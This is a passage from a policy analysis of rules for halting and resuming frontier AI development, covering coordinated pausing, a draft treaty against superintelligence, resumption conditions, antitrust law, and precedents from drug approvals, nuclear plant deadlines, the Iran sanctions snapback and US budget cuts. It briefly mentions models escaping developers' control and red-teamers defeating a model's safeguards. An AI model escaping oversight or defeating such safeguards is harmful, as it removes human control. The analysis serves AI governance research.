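| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn (an invented base rate), odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. The interval around that estimate would correspond to a range from under 3% to about 36%.

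FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis didn't support the conclusion. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and still reported a link. The figures in the table predate that correction, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

A follow-up study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall, 2012), again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these approvals had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that one reason is that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. The study supports the earlier result but isn't a fully independent check, because the two share a lead author and a subject.

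Difficult applications take longer, so drugs with worrying data may reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble later, even if nobody rushed. Neither study can easily rule this out. The comparison also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a good drug sooner. The studies therefore don't show that the FDA should have no deadlines.

The bunching is the part of the finding most likely to carry over to AI, since any agency with a heavy workload and a fixed date will tend to finish many reviews just before it. The effect on safety could be larger than it is for drugs. Drug reviewers work from completed trials and use established methods, but Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, so an AI evaluator may have to spend much of its 60 days designing the test. The effect could also be smaller, because a developer can change a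 hosted model in an afternoon if a problem appears, much faster than a drug can be recalled from pharmacies.

The FDA evidence also fits a dwell limit better than it fits OpenAI's plan. FDA reviewers had to approve a drug before anyone could sell it, so a late review put them under pressure to say yes. Under OpenAI's plan, an overworked CAISI could let the time run out, and the danger would be a missing review more than a careless one. The certifier in a dwell limit is closer to the FDA's position, with two months to examine a safety case while hospitals wait to hear whether they will lose their tool.

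The FDA uses default-to-proceed at an earlier stage. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the agency objects. Those first trials usually involve small numbers of closely watched volunteers, so a mistake at this stage harms far fewer people than a mistaken approval. An AI law could similarly let a few dozen vetted hospitals use a model when its review is late, while general release still waits for the reviewer's decision.

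## The case for halting first and setting conditions for resuming

Most of the rules discussed so far allow a developer to keep a dangerous model running for a while, whether for six months at rung 2 or nine more under waivers. People who favour halting first think this delay leads to further delays, because once hospitals depend on a model and the company depends on the income, everyone involved has a reason to postpone the halt again.

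Halting first would remove rung 2 from the invented ladder. The halt would begin on 1 March, when the model crosses the threshold, and last until the developer showed that its filter and security worked. If the engineers' completion date slipped from June to September, the delay would extend the halt rather than the period of sales. At the invented 1% monthly risk used earlier, halting first avoids the roughly 6% chance of serious misuse that builds up over a six-month time limit. But the public loses the model for those months even if the interim measures would have been enough to protect people.

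### Stopping every developer when one model fails

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023. It has five steps.

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
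3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and builds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

Stopping every developer in the scheme makes sense if models built in similar ways tend to develop similar abilities. It also keeps a developer that stops from falling behind the others. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, though the question didn't cover whether competitors should pause too.

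The drawback is that one false alarm stops the whole industry. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of wrongly reporting danger. The chance of at least one needless general pause in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Alaga and Schuett therefore want the danger threshold to be very high. They don't say where it should be, or how similar two models must be for a failed test of one to pause work on the other. They also warn that a developer might trigger a pause dishonestly to catch up with the leader or hold back its rivals.

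They suggest that the standard for resuming might be higher than the standard for avoiding a pause. Test results vary by chance, so a developer that can keep retesting may eventually pass without improving anything. Suppose outside experts can defeat a filter 10% of the time on average, and the developer may resume if the experts succeed in no more than three of 40 attempts. The filter has a 42% chance of passing one such test and an 81% chance of passing at least one of three. If the developer may resume only when all 40 attempts fail, the chance of passing at least one of three tests falls to about 4%.

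The scheme could take four forms, which differ most in who decides that work may resume.

| Form | Who checks that developers have stopped | Who decides that they may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer |
| A contract between developers | The developers | The developers together |
| A shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
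| A law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 resembled the voluntary form, because the company judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough. Alaga and Schuett like that form least. They think a shared auditor best balances usefulness and feasibility for now, and that governments should eventually require pauses by law. A contract is weak in that a developer can break it and pay the penalty.

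### Stopping before any model fails

Coordinated pausing still depends on a test catching the danger in time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should halt development before anyone trains a model that has them. (Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.) Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones.

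Their draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Some existing models were trained with more than the ban would allow, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24. People could still use existing AI, but anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

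The treaty also restricts research into better training methods, because a limit on computing power becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a permitted run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 243 times as many operations today. At the same rate, a threshold of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection.

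The provisions for review and withdrawal make the halt hard to end. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend the treaty only by consensus, so either country can block changes that would weaken its main terms. A technical body tests the models that countries train within the limits to see whether the thresholds need to change. It can revise definitions and methods faster than the council can amend the treaty, but the council can veto its revisions. The treaty continues whatever happens at the reviews that all members hold every three years.

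A country may leave the agreement if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and must give 12 months' notice. During that year it has to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

The draft treaty has unlimited duration, and its article on duration gives no test for when the danger has passed. In the accompanying discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest that before ending the halt, governments might require a record of solving alignment problems over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development cautiously. They leave the details open, so two governments could agree to the halt while expecting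 to require very different evidence before ending it.

### What should count as a reason to resume

Finke (2026) addresses that gap in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that limits computing power for training, and asks when the parties should raise the limit. He first looks at how earlier treaties end.

| Treaty | Length | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
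|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months | Later treaties replaced it |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years, then until a member gives notice | Two years | Ended after Japan gave notice |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many members don't recognise |
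| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and gave notice again |
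| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives the notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text requires three.) None of these treaties defines when it has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mostly cover members that want to leave early. Members can also violate a treaty without leaving it. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Boris Yeltsin admitted as president of Russia that his country had violated it.

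Finke proposes four criteria for a good condition, in order of priority, and uses them to grade seven options. The condition should be *accurate*, so that the parties meet it only when they have dealt with the risk, even if companies try to game it. It should preserve *sovereignty*, because a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. It should be *verifiable*, so that everyone can agree on whether the parties have met it. It should also have a successful *precedent*.

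| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
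| Conditions that a later body sets | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgment, but the reasons behind them are useful. A fixed date is easy to verify but can arrive before anyone has reduced the risk, and developers who expect the limit to lapse could spend the time preparing to race. A period without incidents shows only that AI is safe under the limit, and someone who wants to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. If the condition is a global project that must include a particular country, that country can prolong the halt by staying out.

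Progress in preparedness is the only option with high accuracy, but it is difficult to turn into a test. Finke considers a council of experts, a list of research problems to solve, mathematical proofs of safety, and tests in which people try to defeat a model's safeguards. In one such test he cites, nobody obtained harmful answers to all ten questions in a combined 3,000 hours. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days, so a treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limit too soon.

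Finke therefore recommends that the parties restrict AI first and write the conditions later. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree by the end of that period, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to study the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. For AI, the limits would apply from the start, because the technology changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

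Under Finke's proposed treaty, any party could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the treaty that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for the largest type of data centre is 12 months, but developers have built one frontier data centre in about four. Four months' notice would let the treaty's members resume by the time the outsider was ready. That is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

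Under the 12-month wait that Scher and colleagues propose, an outsider that built its data centre in four months could train models for eight months before a member was free to do the same. But their treaty relies on the other members to stop the outsider rather than match it, and it requires any country that leaves to give up its chips.

### Why an expiry date weakens a halt

An expiry date on a waiver helps restore the safety requirement, but one on a halt has the opposite effect, because development resumes if nobody renews the halt.

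Suppose two governments control a halt, and in any year each has a 90% chance of wanting it to continue, independently of the other. If both must vote each year to renew the halt, it has an 81% chance of surviving each vote and lasts a little over five years on average. If the halt instead continues until both vote to lift it, the chance of lifting it is 1% a year and it lasts 100 years on average. The governments hold the same opinions in both cases, so the default clearly matters a great deal, though neither figure is a forecast because their views would change as evidence came in.

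A weakness of Finke's recommendation is that a country that wanted to resume could reject every condition the new organisation proposed, refuse the two-year extension and wait for the treaty to end. The parties could avoid this by keeping the limit in force until they agreed on a set of conditions, but then a country that wanted a permanent halt could reject every condition. Governments might also be less willing to sign, which is partly why Finke accepts a weaker default.

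A cap on renewals helps to end a safety waiver, but it also helped to end New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of no more than five years. The extension took effect in February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to end. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

### How the Iran sanctions returned without a vote to restore them

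A government may be more willing to lift a halt if it can easily bring the halt back. UN Security Council Resolution 2231, adopted in July 2015, lifted UN sanctions on Iran but gave several governments the power to restore them. The resolution was part of a deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran broke the limits, so the negotiators included a "snapback" provision, under which the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

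Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council had adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. If no member proposed such a resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one, so nobody could keep the question off the agenda.

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Britain, France or the United States could therefore veto a resolution to keep sanctions lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, because that required no resolution.

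France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the countdown on 28 August 2025. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran resumed talks, gave inspectors access and accounted for its enriched uranium, but the two sides reached no agreement. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin on 26 September, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of the 27th.

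Neither resolution came close to nine votes, so the vetoes of Britain, France and the United States made no difference. The default mattered because, under the ordinary procedure, either Russia or China alone could have blocked a resolution to reimpose the sanctions, even though the nine countries that opposed lifting them would have had enough votes to pass it.

The snapback was automatic only once someone had triggered it. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, but the Europeans waited six years to act. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but it had left the deal two years earlier, and most Council members held that it no longer had the right. The power to trigger it was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, which probably helped the Europeans decide. The sanctions returned in law, but Russia and China rejected them as invalid, which made them harder to enforce.

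An AI treaty could copy the procedure and avoid some of these problems. After a halt ended, any of several countries could report that a safeguard had failed, and the halt would return unless the members voted to let work continue. The treaty would have to list those countries by name so that nobody could dispute their standing, and the power to restart the halt should not expire while the danger remains. Thirty days may also be too long to wait for a decision about AI. If a model has escaped its developer's control, work should stop while the members decide.

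### Lost benefits and a halt that never ends

The main drawback of halting first is losing whatever good the unbuilt models would have done. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI abilities and America's technological lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. But they say most current uses could continue, including specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

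Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, make a similar reply in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Some would have a model's weights built in. These sell poorly today because new models soon replace old ones, but a halt would solve that problem. The professors, who helped write the report behind the proposal, think such a pause could last a decade or more. They admit that the owners of the approved models might become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

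Keeping today's models doesn't help a patient who needs a drug that only a better model would have found. This harm grows the longer a halt lasts, while each extra year probably adds less to safety than the one before. An opponent can therefore accept a two-year halt but object to rules that might let it last 50 years.

Some halts on technology have been brief. In 1974, biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed most of them under agreed precautions after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany suspended operations at its oldest nuclear plants for three months, but those plants never reopened. The halt didn't become permanent by default, because parliament voted that summer to phase out nuclear power, but shutting the plants first may have made the vote easier.

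Scher and colleagues defend a halt that could last decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they add that governments could end a longer one early. Some researchers hope to shorten the halt by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that stronger ones may not be safe enough to trust with it.

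Scher and colleagues' point about ending the halt early holds only if the governments can agree. Under the treaty's consensus rule, one country could keep the halt in place after the other was ready to end it, perhaps because it was behind in AI and benefited from the delay. A halt would also give governments broad powers to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but think a race to superintelligence would concentrate far more power in a few hands.

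Alaga and Schuett warn that if developers keep improving their methods during a pause, these improvements could combine to cause a sudden jump in models' abilities when large training runs resume. Finke envisions raising the limit gradually, in steps, which would give evaluators a chance to examine each generation of models before the next.

### Countries outside the agreement

A halt in one country mostly gives its rivals time to catch up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Alaga and Schuett were less worried in 2023. They expected pauses to be short, American export controls to keep advanced chips out of China, and Chinese companies to avoid frontier language models for fear of the Communist Party.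 The last of these expectations now looks wrong, since Finke estimates that Chinese models are only about seven months behind American ones.

Supporters of a longer halt argue that the chip supply would make it hard to evade. The Berkeley professors point out in Mint that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that it buys its mirrors from one German firm. They estimate that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A country evading the halt would have to hide a very large operation for a long time, or pretend the chips were for something else.

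This argument is strongest at the start of a halt. It weakens if training methods become more efficient, so that a secret project needs fewer chips, or if the members fail to find the chips that people already own. A halt that begins later would also be harder to enforce because there would be more chips to find.

### Whether companies can legally agree to stop

Companies could act before governments do, but an agreement between American competitors to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight, a law firm, examined the problem after Amodei called on frontier developers to coordinate in September 2026. A court would probably ask first whether the agreement was a "naked" restriction on output, one whose only purpose is to limit what competitors produce. Such agreements are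 illegal whatever their effects, and a safety motive is unlikely to make them legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court instead weighs its benefits to competition against its harms.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work by the cheapest bidder.

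According to Holland & Knight, a court would treat a promise to slow development together very differently from a joint investment in safety research that left each company to set its own timetable. Existing joint-research laws offer only partial protection. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". These details make the pause more likely to hold, but also make it look more like a deal between competitors about when to release their products.

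Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer could make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor could pass on news of a failed test. This might reduce the legal risk but wouldn't remove it. US courts can find that competitors who coordinated through a middleman had an unlawful agreement with each other, as they did in the case over Apple's e-book prices.

A law requiring every developer to stop would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for safety pauses. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that some forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. An exemption could set the terms of a halt, for instance by protecting an agreement only if an independent body decides when work may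 resume.

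## Whether automatic stops take effect when they fall due

A time limit at rung 2 or a cap on waivers is useful only if the halt begins on the day it falls due. Sceptics expect the authority to back down, and time inconsistency gives it a reason to. Other fields have used automatic consequences with fixed dates for decades, and only some took effect. The cases below were chosen for their clear dates and known outcomes, so the share that took effect doesn't show how often such rules work in general.

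### Repair limits at American nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor needs electricity to cool its fuel even after it shuts down. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators supply the power, and each plant has a spare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets a plant run without its full set of backup equipment only for a specified time, after which the operators must put the reactor in a safe condition. At the Vermont Yankee plant, the NRC limit for one failed diesel was seven days, provided the cooling systems connected to the working diesel also worked. At many other plants, the limit is 72 hours.

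Suppose a plant has two diesels and a 72-hour limit, and one diesel fails a test at 8 a.m. on Monday. Under the NRC's standard terms for a common type of reactor, the week would go as follows.

| Time | What the operators must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Checked the plant's connections to the grid, which they must check again every eight hours |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Established that the other diesel does not have the same fault |
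| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Repaired the diesel, or else they must begin shutting down |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | Stopped the nuclear chain reaction |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | Cooled the reactor to a cold shutdown |

If the other diesel fails on Tuesday evening, the operators have two hours instead of the rest of the 72. According to the NRC, they don't have to begin shutting down at once because a sudden shutdown could destabilise the grid, which by then is the plant's only source of outside power. Stopping an AI system suddenly could also be risky, so a halt could allow a few hours or days if hospitals needed time to switch to another tool.

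Two consecutive time limits can allow a longer delay than either does alone. An NRC document describes a plant whose third diesel powered one emergency cooling system. If the operators did not repair the diesel within 72 hours, they only had to declare the cooling system out of service, not shut down the plant. That declaration started a separate limit for the cooling system, so the plant could run for 17 days in all. A trigger ladder could have the same flaw if missing one time limit only started another.

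The NRC can also let a plant keep running past its limit. It accepts that its rules cannot cover every situation, so an operator may ask for a "notice of enforcement discretion". NRC staff may choose not to enforce a licence condition in response. The NRC's *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists these notices from 2000 to early 2025. The counts below leave out two refusals, as well as 54 entries from July 2002 that name individual people at one plant.

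| Years | Notices granted | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 63 | 12.6 |
| 2005–2009 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 2010–2014 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 2015–2019 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 2020–2024 | 14 | 2.8 |

The United States had just under 100 reactors for most of the list's last ten years, so the 22 notices from those years average about one per reactor every 40 to 45 years. Exceptions are rare, but the NRC seldom refuses a request, with only two refusals listed in 25 years. Operators who expected a refusal may not have asked. The list also leaves out plants that shut down on time, so it can't show what share of expiring limits the NRC excused.

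Some of the limits have become looser. In one notice, the NRC offered a group of plants a model application for extending the repair time for a containment spray system from 72 hours to seven days. At the Cooper plant in Nebraska, a temporary NRC licence note about diesel fuel applied until workers had cleaned and coated a storage tank, "but no later than November 30, 2004". Both changes went through a formal licence amendment, a process too slow to give an operator with a broken diesel a new permanent limit overnight.

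### Japan's deadline for anti-terrorism facilities

After the Fukushima accident, Japan required each nuclear plant to build a backup control centre, with its own pumps and power supply, from which staff could cool the reactor if terrorists crashed an aircraft into it. The rules took effect in July 2013 and gave every plant five years to comply. In 2016 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority kept the five-year limit but counted it from a later date, when it approved the construction plan for each main plant. It reasoned that engineers could not design the backup until they knew the details of the main plant.

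The power companies asked for more time in 2019. *「テロ対策施設」猶予期間* (Sakagami, 2026), a set of slides for a citizens' group that monitors nuclear regulation, says the authority refused because no disaster or economic change had caused the delays, and because it could no longer impose new standards on existing plants if deadlines kept sliding. According to The Japan Times (2020), the authority said in April 2019 that it would not let reactors operate past the deadline without the facilities.

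The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *特定重大事故等対処施設が法定の期限内に完成しない場合の具体的な手続について* (2019) set out the procedure for stopping a reactor whose severe-accident facility was not finished by the legal deadline. About six weeks before the deadline, the authority would invite the operator to respond. About a week before, it would order the plant to stop. The reactor had to be in cold shutdown from the day after the deadline, and the order would lapse when the new facility passed inspection. In October 2019 the authority added that it would not issue an order if the operator had already shut the reactor for an inspection and clearly intended to keep it shut.

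Kyushu Electric Power announced that same month that it would stop both reactors at its Sendai plant rather than wait for the order it expected. Unit 1 went offline on 16 March 2020, a day before its deadline. It was the first Japanese reactor to stop for this reason, according to World Nuclear News' *Kyushu misses deadline for Sendai 1 emergency facilities* (2020). Unit 2 also stopped before its deadline of 21 May, according to *Utility Shuts Down Second Sendai Unit After Failure To Meet Upgrade Schedule* (Dalton, 2020).

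The authority later published the dates for all 12 reactors that have finished their facilities.

| Reactor | Deadline | Facility passed inspection | Time shut after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 | March 2020 | November 2020 | About 8 months |
| Sendai 2 | May 2020 | December 2020 | About 7 months |
| Takahama 3 | August 2020 | December 2020 | About 4 months |
| Takahama 4 | October 2020 | March 2021 | About 5 months |
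| Ikata 3 | March 2021 | October 2021 | About 7 months |
| Takahama 1 | June 2021 | July 2023 | About 2 years 2 months |
| Takahama 2 | June 2021 | August 2023 | About 2 years 4 months |
| Mihama 3 | October 2021 | July 2022 | About 9 months |
| Oi 3 | August 2022 | December 2022 | About 3 months |
| Oi 4 | August 2022 | August 2022 | None, since it was on time |
| Genkai 3 | August 2022 | December 2022 | About 3 months |
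| Genkai 4 | September 2022 | February 2023 | About 5 months |

Takahama 1 and 2 had not yet restarted after Fukushima, so the rule only delayed their return. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021 after ten years idle and had to stop again four months later.

The rule therefore held for every reactor that missed its deadline. But 11 of the 12 missed theirs, which suggests that five years was too short. The authority has since said it chose five years because that is a usual transition period in Japanese law, after weighing the facilities' safety role and the time needed for review and construction.

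In 2025 the companies asked for three more years, citing a shortage of construction workers and new limits on overtime. JAIF's *NRA to Conduct Additional Hearings on Requests to Extend Deadlines* (2025), from the nuclear industry's association, reports that some members of the commission wanted to be flexible, while others warned that eight years without the facilities could change the level of risk. In February 2026 the authority rejected the three-year extension but agreed to review the rule. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said it was not a regulator's role to "enforce rules that cannot be followed", according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026).

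The final decision came on 26 August 2026. The five-year period now starts when the main plant passes its last inspection before use, which is close to the start of commercial operation. Onagawa 2, which would have had to stop in December 2026, now has until December 2029. According to JAIF, the deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 moved from September 2029 to April 2031.

The campaign group FoE Japan's *原子力規制庁向け質問事項案* (2026) argues that this amounts to the extension the authority had just refused, and Onagawa 2 does gain about three years. According to Malay Mail (2026), respondents to the public consultation objected that the authority was giving in to the power companies and that plants should finish the facilities before they start operating. The authority replied that the facilities back up safety equipment that already meets the standard. It also turned down requests for seven to ten years,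 for repeated extensions and for separate deadlines at each plant.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority did keep the rule strict for reactors already past their deadlines, Tokai 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7, which get no new grace period. Its *実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の位置、構造及び設備の基準に関する規則及び実用発電用原子炉及びその附属施設の技術基準に関する規則案に対する意見公募の結果及び規則の改正* (2026) explains that operators might lose the will to build early if they could get a second grace period after the first ran out. This is the time-inconsistency argument, although the same worry applies to Onagawa 2, whose operator got relief four months before the reactor was due to stop.

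A stop also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 can't run until its antiterrorism facility is ready. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Delays Antiterror Facility Completion at Niigata N-Plant* reports that the target has slipped from October 2025 to August 2029, and that the plant's manager now hopes for April 2031. The contractor blames labour shortages. The rule does ensure that the reactor stays off during the delay.

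South Korea has had a similar stop with a different cause. The Kori 3 reactor shut down on 28 September 2024, when its 40-year operating period ended before regulators had approved an extension, and stayed idle for more than two years. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Fix outdated rules on nuclear plant extensions*, an editorial in favour of faster reviews, blames the delay on a late application, extensive legal requirements and too few qualified reviewers. It prefers the American rule, under which a reactor may keep running if its owner applied for renewal in time. Kori 3 shows that a default-to-pause rule can hold for years at great expense, even when the government causes much of the delay.

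### American cities that miss air-quality dates

The US Clean Air Act has something close to automatic escalation. Since 1990 it has sorted areas with too much ozone, the main ingredient of smog, into five classes from "marginal" to "extreme", each with a deadline for meeting the national standard. If an area in one of the lowest three classes misses its deadline, the law moves it up at least one class. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may grant two one-year extensions, but only if the state has kept its other commitments and the air has nearly met the standard.

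A higher class brings stricter rules and a later deadline. A factory in a "serious" area counts as a major source of pollution if it could emit 50 tons a year of certain chemicals, but the threshold drops to 25 tons in a "severe" area, which means many smaller businesses need permits. The severe area also gets several more years to clean its air. Drafters of an AI ladder could copy the stricter requirements without the extra time, so that a developer doesn't gain by being late with its filter.

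Under the law, reclassification happens "by operation of law", but only after the EPA determines that the area missed its deadline. The EPA has six months from the deadline to do this and often takes longer. Denver's deadline was 20 July 2021, so the determination was due in January 2022. Its reclassification from serious to severe took effect in November 2022.

The EPA has also tried to avoid reclassifying an area at all. When Washington, D.C., missed its November 1999 deadline, the EPA gave it until 2005 without moving it up a class, arguing that much of its pollution blew in from other states. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 2002 a federal appeals court held that the EPA had no power to do this. The EPA reclassified Washington as severe in January 2003. Its new deadline was November 2005, the same as under the unlawful extension, but local businesses now faced the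 stricter rules.

The escalation happened because the law's wording was clear and an outsider could go to court, but it came more than three years late. A rule for AI could reduce such delays by treating a milestone as missed unless a certifier has confirmed that it was met, so that nobody has to issue a finding of failure.

### The hazardous-waste "hammers"

By 1984, Congress had lost patience with the EPA's slow progress on hazardous waste. It set deadlines for the agency to decide how companies must treat each type of waste before burying it. If the EPA missed a deadline, a ban or restriction written into the law, known as a "hammer", would take effect instead.

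| Waste | Date | If the EPA had set no standard |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | A ban on land disposal |
| A list based on California's rules | July 1987 | A ban on land disposal |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 1988 | Disposal in landfills and ponds only at better-equipped sites, and only if no practical treatment was available |
| Second third | June 1989 | The same restriction |
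| Everything left | May 1990 | A ban on land disposal |

The EPA issued its main rules on time at each stage, and signed the last on 8 May 1990, the day it was due. This is unusual for a US agency. The threat of a ban probably worked because industry feared it too. Companies that would normally have lobbied for delay wanted the EPA to finish, because they preferred a standard they could meet to a ban.

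Some of the automatic restrictions did take effect. The EPA left some wastes in the first group without standards, so the milder restriction applied to them until 1990. The agency could also postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked the capacity to treat a waste, and it often did. Haste may also have caused mistakes. The EPA signed the May 1990 rule on the last permitted day, much like the drug approvals that bunched up before review deadlines, and a federal appeals court struck down parts of the rule two years later. The court's decision doesn't prove that haste was the cause.

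The same law contained a stop for the waste sites themselves, which is closer to a dwell limit. Many sites were operating on temporary permission, which ended on 8 November 1985 for any land disposal site unless its owner had applied for a full permit and certified that the site's groundwater was monitored and that the owner could pay for accidents. Most sites lost their permission that day. The requirements were specific, owners had a year's notice, and the EPA didn't have to prove that any site was leaking.

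### Automatic budget cuts

In 2011 Congress told a committee of its members to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years. If it failed, automatic cuts, known as a sequester, would fall on both military and domestic spending from January 2013. Congress meant the cuts to be so unwelcome to both parties that they would agree on something better. The committee gave up in November 2011 without an agreement.

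Congress delayed the automatic spending cuts by two months and reduced them, and about $85 billion in cuts took effect on 1 March 2013. To prevent them, the House, the Senate and the president would have had to agree on a replacement. They didn't, because nearly everyone preferred the cuts, despite disliking them, to one another's alternatives.

The most visible cut lasted less than a week. On 21 April the Federal Aviation Administration began sending air-traffic controllers home without pay for some of their shifts, and flights were soon late across the country. By the 26th Congress had passed a bill letting the agency move money from elsewhere. Most other programmes got no such help that spring. In four deals between 2013 and 2019, Congress then raised the spending limits for every remaining year. A 2% cut to Medicare payments, which patients hardly notice, has lasted much longer, apart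 from a suspension during the pandemic.

Another law, from 2010, orders automatic spending cuts if Congress passes tax cuts or benefits without paying for them. By the end of 2024, Congress had never let these spending cuts happen. It exempted its 2017 tax cuts from the rule within days of passing them.

These outcomes fit the argument that requiring a vote to stop a consequence makes it more likely to take effect, but only when the voters disagree. The parties disagreed in 2013, and the spending cuts took effect. They agreed about late flights and keeping their own tax cuts, so they easily voted to avoid the consequences. A halt that took a popular AI model away from millions of people would look more like the case of the late flights.

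### The European Union's AI Act

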